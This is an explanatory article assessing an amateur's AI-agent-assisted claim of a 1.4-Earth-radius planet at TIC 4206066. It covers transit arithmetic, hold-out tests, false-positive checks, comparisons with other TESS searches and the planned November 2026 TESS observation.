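Amateurs also directed coding agents in the two searches that OpenAI publicised in November 2026, and more is known about how they organised the work than about how Rabtsevych did. According to 凤凰网, Kevin Bond's program used one agent to scan the light curves for suspicious signals and another to examine those signals more closely. Ethan Byrd, founder of the email infrastructure company Primitive, tried several AI models before choosing Astra. He had it review published search methods, write the software and make the first checks on each signal. One branch of his search looked for planets of any kind, and the other concentrated on orbits where a planet might be warm enough for liquid water.

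| Search | Stars | Result | Known-planet check | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabtsevych | 126,000, TESS | Two signals at one star; length of shortlist unpublished | None reported | TESS observation in November 2026 |
| Bond | About 100,000, Kepler | More than 200 signals | 10 confirmed planets found | Astronomer found two signals again |
| Byrd | About 19 million, TESS and other archives | 49 candidates | None reported | Strongest candidate submitted to the TESS team |
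| T16 | 54.4 million, TESS | 11,554 candidates | 928 TOIs found | Follow-up confirmed one planet |

Bond flagged about one star in 500, the T16 team one in 4,700 and Byrd one in 390,000. These rates depend much more on the search method than on the number of planets. Bond's 200 signals are everything his program flagged, including known planets, while Byrd's 49 are those left after a first round of screening. Without an injection test, Byrd's lower rate could mean either that he set a much stricter threshold or that his software missed thousands of planets.

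Bond's check against known planets is useful but incomplete. His program found ten of them, but 凤凰网 does not give the number of known planets among his 100,000 stars, so readers cannot tell whether ten is a good result.

He did, however, have good reason to expect undiscovered planets. He was searching a large group of stars outside Kepler's original list of targets, according to Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute. One of Bond's two best signals comes from a star about half as wide as the Sun, which dims every 13.8 days. If a planet causes the dimming, it is about 2.4 times as wide as Earth and should block roughly 1,900 parts per million of the star's light, a dip nearly eight times as deep as the one in the example above. A signal that strong could go unnoticed for years if few people had searched the star.

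The professional T16 search has the most detailed public record of the four. Its software found about 50,000 possible planets in 83.7 million light curves, and at least one person then looked at each one. After removing known eclipsing stars and duplicates, the team had 11,554 candidates. Roth and colleagues warn that they couldn't inspect so many signals thoroughly and that the list may contain more eclipsing stars than usual.

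An independent comparison supports the warning. *Two Validated Planets and 179 Candidates* (2026), which searched for planets around faint TESS stars, detected 206 of the T16 candidates in its own data. An automated tool called LEO-Vetter classified 89 of them as false alarms, 83 as false positives and 11 as signals from nearby stars, and passed the other 23. LEO-Vetter was right on only 80% of the signals in the Wanderers test, so some of the 183 rejected signals may be real planets. Even so, a large share of the T16 candidates are probably not planets.

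The T16 team confirmed one of its candidates as a planet. It chose a promising signal with a period of 5.06 days and measured the star's motion seven times, which implied a planet with about 0.56 times Jupiter's mass. Roth and colleagues say that this shows their method can find new planets but doesn't show how many of the other candidates are false. The result is also a poor guide to small planets like the one Rabtsevych proposes. Of the 11,143 T16 candidates with measured periods, almost 98% are the size of gas giants, and only 11 are between one and two Earth radii.

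## The two repeating dips of TIC 4206066

TIC 4206066 is a fairly ordinary star, a little smaller than the Sun according to Wright. The press reports don't give its radius, mass, temperature or brightness, although Rabtsevych must have used a value for the radius to calculate the planet's size.

Two typical stars of about the right size give a range. One is 0.8 times as wide as the Sun, with a surface temperature of about 5,200 kelvin (K), and the other is 0.9 times as wide, at about 5,450 K. Stars like these have roughly equal masses and radii in solar units, so their masses are about 0.8 and 0.9 times the Sun's.

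At 116 light-years, such a star would have a magnitude between 8 and 9. That is bright for TESS but too faint to see without binoculars, since fainter stars have higher magnitudes and the naked eye can see only down to about 6. The star lies in or near the southern sky. In MIT's *Observation Sector 98*, the centres of the telescope's four cameras range from about 5 degrees north to 67 degrees south of the celestial equator.

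### The 3.18-day signal

The stronger signal is a dip that lasts about two hours and repeats every 3.18 days. Rabtsevych counted 23 of these dips across the data from 2018, 2020 and late 2025, according to Darth Sahara.

Sector 98 was about twice as long as an ordinary sector, so 23 transits is a smaller share of the expected number than it would be for three ordinary sectors of 27 days, which would contain about 25. Sector 98 ran from 9 November 2025 to 5 January 2026 and covered four orbits of the telescope, where most sectors cover two. NASA's *Sector 98* lists 55.94 days of science data and 1.46 days of pauses.

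| Data | Days | Transits at 3.18 days | Transits at 11.13 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, one sector | About 27 | 8 or 9 | 2 or 3 |
| 2020, one sector | About 27 | 8 or 9 | 2 or 3 |
| Sector 98 | 55.9 | 17 or 18 | 5 |
| Total | About 110 | 33 to 36 | 9 to 11 |

If Rabtsevych used all of Sector 98 and one full sector from each earlier year, he counted only about two-thirds of the possible transits. Gaps in the data explain part of the shortfall. TESS GI's *Sector 91*, a page from the mission's guest investigator programme, shows that a four-week sector in 2025 produced 23.11 days of science data, enough for seven or eight transits at this period. Even if two older sectors lost that much, about 32 transits would remain in total.

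He may have used only half of Sector 98, which would bring the total back to roughly 23. He may also have counted only the dips that were clear by eye, or left out those close to a gap. A planet on a regular orbit should produce a dip at every predicted time for which TESS has good data. Finding 23 dips at 23 such times would be strong evidence for a regular transit. If there were 32 such times, someone would need to show that the other nine dips are present but faint. The press reports give the number of dips he found but not the number of predicted times with good data.

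The published period of 3.18 days is also too rough to calculate transit times from. If the true period is 0.005 days (seven minutes) longer, the error adds up to four days, more than a whole orbit, over the roughly 800 orbits between late 2018 and late 2025. Data this far apart can give a much more precise period. If the middle of a transit is known to within 15 minutes at each end, and the number of orbits in between is right, the period is known to within about two seconds. Tripp gives the period of the GJ 774 signal as 4.225138 days, with an uncertainty of less than a second.

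### What a planet of this size should do

Rabtsevych calculated that the planet would be just over 1.4 times as wide as Earth. With the Sun 109 times as wide as Earth, a planet of 1.4 Earth radii crossing the smaller of the two typical stars would cause a dip of

depth = [1.4 / (0.8 × 109)]² = 0.000258

or 258 parts per million. For the larger star, the depth is 204 parts per million. He must have worked in the opposite direction, from a measured depth to a radius, so this calculation can't test his result. It only shows roughly how deep a dip he measured, which the press reports leave out.

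The size of the orbit follows from Kepler's third law. For a planet much lighter than its star,

a³ = M × P²

where a is the distance from the star in astronomical units (the distance from Earth to the Sun), M is the star's mass in solar masses and P is the period in years. A period of 3.18 days is 0.00871 years. For a star of 0.8 solar masses, a³ is 0.0000606 and a is 0.039. For 0.9 solar masses, a is 0.041. Both are about 6 million kilometres, a tenth of Mercury's distance from the Sun. The star's exact mass hardly matters here because of the cube root: an error of 10% in the mass changes the distance by about 3%.

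Scaling from a known planet gives almost the same distance. NASA's *TIC 67686059 b* describes a planet that orbits a K-type star, a class slightly cooler than the Sun, every 3.5 days at 0.0431 astronomical units. With a 3.18-day orbit, it would be 0.040 astronomical units from its star.

The duration of the dip is a better test than the depth, because it depends very little on the planet's size. On a circular orbit with a radius of 6 million kilometres, the planet travels about 37.7 million kilometres every 76.3 hours, or 494,000 kilometres an hour. A star 0.85 times as wide as the Sun is 1.18 million kilometres across, so the planet would take 2.4 hours to cross the middle of its disc. The range for the two typical stars is 2.3 to 2.5 hours.

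The reported two hours is slightly less than that, but planets rarely cross exactly through the middle of the disc, and paths nearer the edge are shorter. A two-hour transit would mean that the planet passes a little over halfway from the centre of the disc to its edge. The average over all possible paths is about 1.9 hours, so two hours is close to what an astronomer would expect.

This agreement is evidence that the dimming happens at a star of roughly the Sun's density. If the star were a giant five times as wide as the Sun, a central transit at the same period would last about 13 hours. A small, dim star on the same orbit would take about as long to cross, so the agreement doesn't show that the object is a planet.

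### The temperature does not fit

Wright reports that Rabtsevych predicts a surface temperature of around 1,000 °F, which is 811 K. The usual estimate for a planet is its equilibrium temperature, at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. The planet absorbs starlight over a disc but radiates from its whole surface, which has four times the area. If it absorbs all the light and spreads the heat evenly,

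planet temperature = star temperature × √(star radius / 2a)

with both temperatures in kelvin and both distances in the same units. The results are well above 811 K:

| | Smaller star | Larger star |
|---|---|---|
| Star's radius (Sun = 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Depth of dip | 258 parts per million | 204 parts per million |
| Distance from star | 0.039 astronomical units | 0.041 astronomical units |
| Duration of central transit | 2.3 hours | 2.5 hours |
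| Equilibrium temperature | 1,130 K (1,580 °F) | 1,230 K (1,760 °F) |

The GJ 774 candidate can be used to check the formula. Tripp calculates that it receives 15 times as much starlight as Earth and has an equilibrium temperature of 548 K. A planet 0.039 astronomical units from the smaller typical star would receive about 273 times as much as Earth, or 18 times as much as Tripp's candidate. Equilibrium temperature is proportional to the fourth root of the light received, so the planet should be 2.07 times as hot as the candidate, which again gives about 1,130 K.

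The planet at TIC 4206066 would have to reflect about three-quarters or more of the starlight it receives, much like cloud-covered Venus, to stay at 811 K. Wright's description rules out a star only about 0.6 times as wide as the Sun, which would also give roughly the right temperature.

A mistake somewhere between the calculation and the article seems more likely. The number 1,000 would fit much better in Celsius, since the table's temperatures are about 860 and 960 °C. It would also fit in kelvin if the planet reflects 30% of the light, as Earth does. Or 1,000 °F could belong to the other signal, since a planet with an 11.13-day period would have an equilibrium temperature between about 880 and 1,000 °F. Only his calculation could show which explanation is right.

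The discrepancy has little bearing on whether the planet exists, since no one measured the temperature. Wright's comparisons also still hold, because a planet at 1,600 °F would be hotter than Mercury and could melt lead.

Equilibrium temperature is a rough guide to surface temperature. A planet this close to its star probably always keeps the same side facing it. Without an atmosphere to spread heat, the day side would be several hundred degrees hotter than the average and the night side far colder. A thick atmosphere could make the whole surface even hotter.

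### Whether anyone had noticed it before

Rabtsevych wrote on X that nobody knew the planet existed. The press reports repeat or soften the claim, but none describes a search for earlier listings. For GJ 774, Tripp lists where an astronomer should look: the official and community lists on ExoFOP, the NASA Exoplanet Archive, the catalogue exoplanet.eu, the candidates from ExoMiner++ and RAVEN, and the papers linked to the star in SIMBAD. *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (2026) applied RAVEN, an automated search and vetting program, to about 2.2 million stars and produced more than 2,000 vetted candidates.

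This check is especially important because the star is bright. TESS receives several times as much light from a star of magnitude 8 or 9 as from one of magnitude 10. At magnitude 10, the scatter is about 200 parts per million after an hour of averaging. If this star is quiet, its scatter should be closer to 80, falling to about 57 when averaged over a two-hour transit. A dip of 230 parts per million would then be about four times the noise in a single transit, and eight transits would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 11.

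By that estimate, the 2018 data alone would have put the signal well above the official software's threshold of 7.1. It could have gone unlisted for several reasons. The software may not have searched this star in 2018 or 2020. The star may have large spots or flares, which would make it much noisier than the estimate assumes. Or the software may have flagged the dip, and an automated filter or a human reviewer may have set it aside. This last explanation is plausible because many of the T16 candidates around bright stars had already crossed the official threshold without becoming TOIs.

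An earlier flag would weaken the claim that the signal was unknown, but it would also be useful evidence, because it would show that a separate program had found the same dip, perhaps years before Rabtsevych's agents did. The official report on the signal might give measurements of its depth and position that anyone could compare with his. If a reviewer had rejected the signal, the reason would be the first thing to examine.

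### The 11.13-day signal

Wright doesn't say why Rabtsevych finds the 11.13-day signal less convincing. The press reports also don't give the signal's depth or duration, so readers can't estimate the size of a planet that might cause it.

The small number of transits alone calls for caution. As the first table shows, the three data sets can contain at most about 11 at the longer period, compared with 36 at the shorter one. Losing one transit in an ordinary sector to a gap or stray light removes a third or half of that sector's evidence.

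One advantage of a longer orbit is that each transit lasts longer, because the planet moves more slowly. At 3.5 times the period, a transit takes about 1.5 times as long. Suppose two planets of equal size orbit the star, one with each period. Over the same stretch of data, the outer planet spends 43% as much time in transit as the inner one. If the noise is purely random, the signal-to-noise ratio scales with the square root of the time in transit, so the outer planet's ratio is 66% of the inner planet's. If red noise dominates, the longer transits don't help and the figure drops to 53%.

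A dip as deep as the one at 3.18 days would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 7 from two transits in one older sector, based on the rough estimate of the star's noise. That is right at the official threshold. A shallower dip would fall below it, and Rabtsevych would have to rely mostly on the five transits in Sector 98.

The ratio of the two periods, 11.13 to 3.18, is 3.50, so seven of the shorter periods last as long as two of the longer ones. This may be chance. Allowing for rounding, about 3% of randomly chosen ratios would fall as close to a whole or half number. Real planets can also have periods in simple ratios, although 7 to 2 is uncommon.

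The second pattern could also be an artifact of the search. If a program looks for a second planet without removing the first one's dips, it can find those dips again at a multiple of their true period. At 3.5 times the period, every other "transit" in the second pattern would be one of the original dips, and the rest would be noise. The average dip would then be about half as deep as the original, like that of a smaller second planet.

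The usual precaution is to remove the measurements taken during the first planet's transits and search the rest. If the 11.13-day pattern is still there, the first planet isn't producing it. A coding agent could do this in minutes, and may well have done so for Rabtsevych. Plotting each 11.13-day dip separately would also settle the question, because a real second planet should dim the star every time.

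### What the light cannot show

A light curve gives the planet's period and its size relative to the star, along with some information about the star's density and the planet's path across the star's disc. The planet's estimated size depends on the star's assumed size, so if the star is 5% wider than Rabtsevych assumed, the planet is also 5% wider than estimated.

Light from an unseen second star would cause a larger error. If TIC 4206066 were two equally bright stars too close together for TESS to separate, the planet would have to block twice the share of its own star's light to produce the same dip. Its radius would then be about 2.0 times Earth's, if its star were the size he assumed, and it could easily be a different kind of planet.

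The light curve of a small planet like this one gives almost no information about its mass, because planets of the same width block the same amount of light whatever they are made of. At 1.4 Earth radii, a planet with Earth's mixture of rock and iron would have about three times Earth's mass, while one that was half water would have less than twice Earth's mass. Most planets of this size with measured masses are dense enough to be mainly rock, so rock is a reasonable guess for this one, though the guess is based only on other planets.

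NASA gives the radius of TIC 67686059 b as 0.231 times Jupiter's, or about 2.6 times Earth's, and its mass as 7.23 times Earth's. Knowing the mass as well as the radius makes it possible to calculate the planet's average density, which is about 40% of Earth's and too low for a planet made only of rock and iron.

Measuring the mass of any planet at TIC 4206066 would be difficult but possible. A planet of three Earth masses on a 3.18-day orbit would move the star back and forth at about 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace. The best spectrographs can detect a motion that small if the star is bright and its surface is calm, and a star of magnitude 8 or 9 is bright enough. The measurement would take many nights on a large telescope, so an astronomer would first want good reason to believe that the dips come from a planet.

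## The seventy-four tests on archived data

Rabtsevych ran 74 tests with Claude Code to try to disprove the planet's existence, and the press reports describe only one of them. In that test, he gave the agent two of his three TESS data sets and asked it to predict when the star would dim in the third. Wright reports that the predictions were correct whichever data set was withheld. Darth Sahara and PCWPlus.hu say only that the model predicted dips in data Rabtsevych had hidden from it, and Darth Sahara presents this result as Rabtsevych's claim.

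The reports don't name the other 73 tests or give the number of tests that the signal passed. Rabtsevych presumably found no result that he thought ruled out a planet, since he later asked for new observations. But some tests may have counted against a planet without ruling it out, and noisy data may have left others inconclusive. He told Wright that the pattern might have another cause.

### Predicting the hidden dips

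Astronomers call this a hold-out test, because they hold back part of the data and predict it from the rest. For a planet on a regular orbit, the prediction takes one line of arithmetic:

Tₙ = T₀ + n × P

T₀ is the time of a reference transit, P is the period and Tₙ is the time of the transit n orbits later. T₀ and P make up the ephemeris. A coding agent can measure the dips in two data sets, fit T₀ and P, and calculate transit times for the third. Once someone has measured the dips, a spreadsheet can do the rest, so a correct prediction is evidence about the star but only weak evidence of the AI's abilities.

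Any error in the period grows with every orbit. If P is ten seconds too long, the prediction is 80 seconds late after eight orbits, roughly the length of one sector. It is 38 minutes late after 230 orbits (two years) and 2 hours 14 minutes late after 804 (seven years), by which time the predicted moment falls outside the two-hour dip. When the errors in T₀ and P are independent, the total is:

timing error = √[(error in T₀)² + (n × error in P)²]

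The three arrangements therefore differ in difficulty. Wright doesn't say how accurately the agent timed the dips, so this example assumes that each data set fixes the time of a transit near its middle to within 10 minutes. It also assumes that the middle of the 2018 data comes 230 orbits before the middle of the 2020 data and 804 orbits before the middle of the 2025 data.

To predict the 2025 transit from the other two, the agent divides the time between the 2018 and 2020 transits by 230 to get the period. Each transit time is uncertain by 10 minutes, so the difference is uncertain by about 14 minutes and the period by 14/230 of a minute, or 3.7 seconds. T₀ is best placed halfway between the two known data sets, where averaging reduces its error to about 7 minutes. The 2025 data are 689 orbits from that point, so the period error grows to 42 minutes. The formula combines this with the error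 in T₀ to give a total of 43 minutes.

| Hidden data | Data given to the agent | Error in period | Orbits from halfway point | Error in predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2018 and 2025 | 1.1 seconds | 172 | 8 minutes |
| 2018 | 2020 and 2025 | 1.5 seconds | 517 | 15 minutes |
| 2025 | 2018 and 2020 | 3.7 seconds | 689 | 43 minutes |

The predicted time of a dip in 2025 is more than five times as uncertain as that of one in 2020. The 2020 data lie between the other two sets, so the agent only has to interpolate, but to reach 2025 it has to extrapolate five years beyond two years of data. With an error of 43 minutes, the predicted time would still fall inside the dip about five times in six. If the agent could time the dips only to within 20 minutes, the chance would fall to about one in two.

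The agent also has to count the orbits correctly. If it counted 231 orbits between 2018 and 2020 instead of 230, its period would be 20 minutes too short. The fitted times would still match the middle of both data sets, but the predictions for 2025 would be wrong by about a day and a half. Correct predictions for 2025 are therefore good evidence that the count was right.

### How much the three successes are worth

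A two-hour transit that repeats every 76.3 hours takes up 2.6% of the time, so someone who knew the period but picked the starting time at random would hit the dip about once in 38 attempts. It would be a mistake to multiply the odds of three such successes together and conclude that luck would produce them only once in 55,000 attempts.

On a graph of transit time against orbit number, each data set supplies one point, and a planet on a regular orbit puts all three points on a straight line. A line always fits two points, so the only test is whether the third lies on it. Hiding a different point each time repeats the same test. In the example above, if the 2025 prediction is wrong by an hour, the 2020 prediction must be wrong by 17 minutes and the 2018 prediction by 24. Once the agent passed the 2025 test, it was bound to pass the other two as long as it used the same measured times and orbit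 counts, so the three successes are about as much evidence as one.

The 2.6% assumes that the hidden data contain dips that a guess could match, so it is also not the probability that the planet doesn't exist. If the signal had come from noise in the newest data, the older data would probably have shown no clear dip at the predicted times, so the dips there are useful evidence.

But Rabtsevych had already seen those dips. By Wright's account, he chose the star and checked it in the older data before he ran the 74 tests. If the dips had disappeared in the older data, he would probably have dropped the star before the hold-out test, so the signal had largely passed that test before he hid any data.

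The problem would be worse if he had compared many stars across all three data sets before choosing one. If 100 stars each had an unrelated dip in every data set, all with about the right spacing, two or three would line up by luck and then pass the hold-out test. The order of events Wright gives suggests that Rabtsevych did not choose his star this way.

Keeping data from a coding agent also takes some care. Claude Code can read files in its working folder and has access to earlier messages in the session. If a previous program had saved the period and reference time from all 23 dips, or if Rabtsevych had mentioned them in a prompt, the agent could have inadvertently used them in its predictions. With internet access, it could also have downloaded the hidden data from the public archive. A safer method is to start a new session in an empty folder, block the internet, supply only the two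 data sets and save the predictions before opening the third. The press reports don't explain how he hid the data.

They also don't define what counts as a correct prediction. It could mean that the predicted time fell somewhere in the dip, or within a few minutes of its centre. Tripp gives a more useful kind of result for GJ 774, where the dip at the predicted times in 2026 was about seven times as large as its uncertainty. A similar number for each of Rabtsevych's three arrangements would let readers tell a clear detection from a marginal one.

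A signal can also be precisely periodic without coming from a planet. TOI-4000.01 is a false positive, yet Raetz lists its period as 3.7027104 days, with an uncertainty of half a second. Over 800 orbits, or about eight years, that uncertainty adds up to less than seven minutes, so the signal would probably pass a hold-out test like Rabtsevych's easily.

### Why 74 tests are not 74 pieces of evidence

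Tests run on the same light curve are all affected by its flaws. An agent can also produce many tests by changing one setting at a time, for example by repeating the search with smoothing windows of 12, 18, 24 and 36 hours. This is a reasonable way to check that a dip doesn't depend on the window. But the four results will usually agree whatever causes the dip, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

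A test helps identify a planet only if planets and the alternatives would pass it at different rates. If 95% of planets and 95% of eclipsing stars would pass, a pass doesn't make a planet any more likely relative to an eclipsing star. If only 10% of eclipsing stars would pass, a pass multiplies the odds of a planet over an eclipsing star by 9.5. Passing a second, equally good test on independent data raises that factor to about 90, while repeating the first test on the same data leaves it at 9.5. Seventy tests of whether the dips are regular would therefore do less to identify their cause than one good test for a second star.

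A perfect score would be a little suspicious. Astronomers often set a test so that 5% of real planets fail it by chance. If all 74 tests were like this and independent, a real planet would fail three or four on average and pass them all only about 2% of the time. A perfect score would therefore suggest that the tests overlapped heavily or were very lenient. A list with a few failures and an explanation of each would be more convincing than the number of tests passed.

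The total is also a poor measure of effort. In its instructions for volunteers' agents, Wanderers estimates that an agent needs one to three minutes to give a full second opinion on a TESS candidate. At three minutes each, 74 tests would take an agent less than four hours, though Rabtsevych may have spent far longer on his.

Rabtsevych could have checked whether the 74 tests distinguish planets from false positives by having Claude Code run them on other stars. He could have used, for example, 20 confirmed planets and 20 known false positives with similar dips, all with their names removed. If the false positives had passed nearly as many tests as the planets, a high score for TIC 4206066 would mean very little. The press reports mention no such comparison.

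### Checks for causes other than a planet

Astronomers have a standard set of checks for the most common false positives. humancto's *Live Results from NASA TESS Data*, a hobby project's web page, lists several to run before anyone claims a discovery. Free software, such as the Python package exoVetter that Cowing describes, can calculate many of the necessary measurements. Claude Code could have run every check in the table, and some or all of them may be among the 73 tests that the reports don't describe.

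| Check | Result that would count against a planet | Reported for TIC 4206066? |
|---|---|---|
| Odd and even transits | Alternate dips have different depths | No |
| Secondary eclipse | A smaller dip appears between transits | No |
| Centre of light | The missing light comes from beside the star | No |
| Neighbouring stars | A faint eclipsing pair shares the star's pixels | No |
| Stellar rotation | Spots vary with the same period or twice that period | No |
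| Instrument effects | Other stars dim at the same moments | No, but the dips appear in three data sets |

The dip is too shallow to come from an ordinary star passing fully in front of TIC 4206066, the simplest alternative to a planet. Even the smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter, and an object of that size would block about 1.4% of the light from a star 0.85 times as wide as the Sun. The dip at TIC 4206066 is probably about 230 parts per million, or 60 times shallower. A companion star could still cause it by grazing the edge of the target's disc, but a dip this shallow more often comes from a fainter pair of eclipsing stars whose light mixes with the target's.

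**Odd and even transits.** If the 3.18-day dips came from two similar stars orbiting each other every 6.36 days, deeper and shallower eclipses would alternate unless the stars were almost identical. To check, an astronomer numbers the dips and compares the average depths of the odd and even ones.

The 23 dips that Rabtsevych counted would split into roughly 12 odd and 11 even ones. The star's brightness suggests noise of about 57 parts per million per transit, which would make the difference between the average odd and even depths uncertain by about 24 parts per million. The check could then reliably detect a difference of about 70 parts per million, almost a third of the dip's depth. A pair of stars with alternating dips of 210 and 250 parts per million would probably pass.

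**Secondary eclipse.** If the stars in a pair are very different, the period is correct, but a second, smaller dip should appear when the dimmer star passes behind the brighter one. On a circular orbit, this happens exactly halfway between transits. A planet also passes behind its star, but one of this size and distance would reflect at most about 2 parts per million of the starlight, far too little for TESS to detect.

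Averaged over 23 orbits, the noise would be about 12 parts per million, so a dip of at least 36 parts per million halfway between transits would be strong evidence against a planet. This check would detect any pair of eclipsing stars whose smaller eclipse is at least about a sixth as deep as the larger one. It works best alongside the odd–even comparison, because when the stars are nearly equal, the second eclipse can be mistaken for another transit. If the orbit is elongated, the second eclipse can come at a different point, so a careful search covers the whole orbit.

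**Neighbouring stars.** A TESS pixel covers a square of sky about 21 arcseconds wide, and a light curve usually combines several pixels. At a distance of 116 light-years, 21 arcseconds is about 750 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, so a companion star could easily fall in the same pixel. Unrelated background stars can too.

These neighbours can mimic a transit even when they are very faint. A pair of stars that loses half its combined light during an eclipse needs to supply only 460 parts per million of the total light, or about 1/2,200, to reduce the total by 230 parts per million. If TIC 4206066 has a magnitude of about 8.5, the pair would have a magnitude of about 17. The Gaia catalogue includes much fainter stars, so an agent could list the possible sources with one query. However, Gaia can miss a star very close to a bright one, so an empty list would not rule out a hidden pair.

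Tripp also used old photographic plates, a method that suits nearby stars. A nearby star moves noticeably across the sky over several decades, so an old plate can show the star's current position before the star got there. If that spot is empty on the plate, there is no background star behind the target bright enough for the plate to have recorded.

**Centre of light.** Astronomers can also use the TESS images to find which star is dimming. If a neighbour causes the dip, the centre of the combined light moves away from that neighbour each time it dims. The movement is tiny for a shallow dip; a neighbour 20 arcseconds away would move the centre by only about 0.005 arcseconds, or roughly 1/4,500 of a pixel.

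A more direct method is to average the images taken during transits and subtract them from those taken just before and after. The bright spot that remains marks the source of the missing light. With enough transits, an astronomer can often locate the source to within a fraction of a pixel, but stars closer together than that are hard to tell apart.

Tripp tried to separate GJ 774's two stars, which are 0.85 pixels apart, by fitting the shape of each star's image. The fainter star dimmed by 109 ± 115 parts per million, far less than the 1,089 needed if the planet orbited it. For TIC 4206066, a similar measurement would probably be more useful than most other tests an agent could invent, because it uses positional information that the light curve lacks.

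Stellar rotation is an unlikely explanation for the 3.18-day signal. Dark spots usually change a star's brightness gradually, over a large part of its rotation, while the dips at TIC 4206066 last only two hours out of every 76. Spots also grow and fade over weeks or months, so they would be unlikely to produce dips on the same schedule for seven years.

The star's rotation could still interfere with the measurement. If the star rotates every 3.18 or 6.36 days, a poor correction for its slow changes in brightness could leave small dips at regular intervals. To check for this, an astronomer would look for the rotation period in the light curve before any smoothing. The check matters more for the 11.13-day signal, since many stars a little smaller than the Sun rotate in about that time.

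Pulsations, the most common cause of the strong signals in the first Wanderers batch, can also match a planet-like period.

**Instrument effects.** A fault in the telescope usually affects many stars at once, so astronomers check the light curves of nearby stars at the time of each dip. They also look for stray light and small movements of the telescope. Wanderers attributed many of its 301 single dips to the spacecraft because they appeared in the light curves of many stars at the same moment.

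Even without a special test, Rabtsevych's older data are evidence against an instrumental cause for the 3.18-day signal. The telescope's pauses and thruster firings don't follow a 3.18-day cycle, and an instrument error would be unlikely to keep the same schedule in 2018, 2020 and 2025. One or two of the 23 dips could still be instrumental, and removing them would change the measured depth. The 11.13-day signal has fewer transits, so it is more vulnerable to instrument errors.

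A companion with a fifth of the Sun's mass on a 3.18-day orbit would pull TIC 4206066 back and forth at roughly 28 kilometres per second, almost 20,000 times as fast as a small rocky planet would. Outside TESS, the Gaia mission measures the speeds of many bright stars precisely enough to detect such a large movement. Tripp used Gaia speeds to rule out eclipsing companions at GJ 774, and Rabtsevych's agents could have looked up the same kind of data for TIC 4206066. A steady speed would rule out a close companion star that grazes the disc, but not a faint pair of stars in the background.

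### Vetting on a larger scale

The Wanderers pilot is the closest comparison for Rabtsevych's tests, since it also used AI agents on TESS signals. It ruled out all 301 single dips and all 23 repeating signals from its 1,998 stars. Some of the single dips came from giant stars, which are so wide that a planet's dip would be too small to see. Others were short gaps in the data. When the agents found a new kind of mistake, the organisers wrote an automatic check for it and tested the check on known planets to make sure it didn't reject real ones.

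Even a fairly accurate agent can give misleading results when planets are rare. The Wanderers pilot found no planets among 23 signals, but the true share of planets in a search like it could still be as high as about 12%. Suppose it is 12%, and an agent correctly classifies 85% of planets and 85% of false positives, close to the accuracy of single agents in the project's blind test. Out of 1,000 signals, the agent would correctly accept 102 planets and wrongly accept 132 false positives, so more than half of the signals it accepted would not be planets. The signal at TIC 4206066 had already passed Rabtsevych's earlier selection, so it may be more likely to be a planet, but the press reports don't contain enough information to estimate the probability.

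Wanderers tries to reduce these errors by combining several opinions. In an exploratory test, two models, with a stronger one to settle disagreements, judged 93 of 100 known signals correctly. The organisers warn that they still need to confirm this figure on new signals. Under their current instructions, last changed on 4 December 2026, at least two contributors assess each candidate without seeing each other's answers. The project rules out a candidate or passes it on as a likely planet only when agents from at least two AI companies agree. It also mixes in signals with known answers, without identifying them, to find out how far to trust each agent.

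Another of its rules, that "I could not check" is not "passed", would be useful for a list of 74 tests. For example, if the data are too noisy to show a secondary eclipse, the absence of one is not evidence for a planet. An agent that reports only "pass" or "fail" can easily record such a case as a "pass".

Rabtsevych had some of the same protection because he compared answers from different companies' tools. But the reports attribute the 74 tests to Claude Code alone. If one agent wrote the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, a single misunderstanding could have affected all three steps.

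An agent could also have run NASA's classifier ExoMiner++ on TIC 4206066. The classifier's score would have been a useful addition to tests designed for one star. But even with a high score, the signal would still be only a candidate, like the 7,000 that ExoMiner++ identified in its first run.

RAVEN also calculates whether a candidate can be validated. According to the University of Warwick's *AI approach uncovers dozens of hidden planets in NASA’s TESS data*, its astronomers validated more than 100 planets this way, including 31 that were newly detected. In Universe Today's *Scouring TESS Data with AI Reveals a Hundred New Exoplanets*, the lead author gives the total as 118 and says that nearly 1,000 of the more than 2,000 other good candidates were new. Even this professional search of 2.2 million stars left about 17 unvalidated candidates for every planet the team could validate.

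Hardegree-Ullman, of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute, told Wright that AI tools will probably remain useful for searching and basic vetting but "won't necessarily be helpful in the process of confirming planets". He said the biggest challenge is ruling out false positives. His view fits the evidence for TIC 4206066. A coding agent can run every check in the table on archived data, but without suitable observations it can't separate two stars that TESS records as one or measure a planet's mass.

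RAVEN is a partial exception, but it relies on tested estimates of how often each kind of false positive occurs, and passing 74 separate tests doesn't provide those estimates. Tripp used TRICERATOPS, a program that uses such estimates to calculate a false-positive probability for a single star. Rabtsevych's agents could have run it too, but the press reports give no such probability for his planet.

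The RAVEN search may also have included his star, TIC 4206066. It covered TESS's first four years, and so the period of the 2018 and 2020 data, but it is unclear whether the star was among the 2.2 million searched. If it was, the Warwick team may have an independent assessment of the 3.18-day signal.

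## The forecast for the November 2026 observation

Rabtsevych chose TIC 4206066 partly because of what he saw in the archived data, so a fully independent test needed new data. TESS was scheduled to observe the star's part of the sky during Sector 110, from 31 October to 26 November 2026.

### How the star got onto the target list

Rabtsevych sent his report to MIT under the Director's Discretionary Targets scheme, which is for stars outside the mission's regular guest investigator programme. An applicant fills in a proposal and a target list, giving each star a priority between 0 and 1, and emails both to MIT. MIT's instructions don't mention any qualifications or university post. The mission's principal investigator then reviews the targets with the operations team and a science expert whom the investigator selects. They also check that each star will fall on one of the telescope's detectors.

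Proposals are normally due six weeks before a sector begins, so the deadline for Sector 110 was 19 September. MIT sometimes accepts them as late as two weeks before the start if the applicant explains the circumstances. Rabtsevych searched and tested for about two weeks in September, so he may well have needed the later deadline.

MIT lists his request as programme 100, the same number Darth Sahara gives. The request is for one star to be measured every two minutes. The request's title describes "a nearby K-dwarf with a 1.4R planet candidate". K dwarfs are cooler than about 5,300 K, so the smaller of the two typical stars used in the earlier estimates is probably the closer match.

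Approval meant that TESS would save a small cut-out of the image around the star every two minutes, but it didn't change where the telescope pointed. In July 2025, NASA's *D.3C(S) TESS General Investigator* (2025), a guide for people proposing observations, already gave the dates and approximate pointing of Sector 110. Without Rabtsevych's request, the star would still have appeared in the full-frame images taken every 200 seconds.

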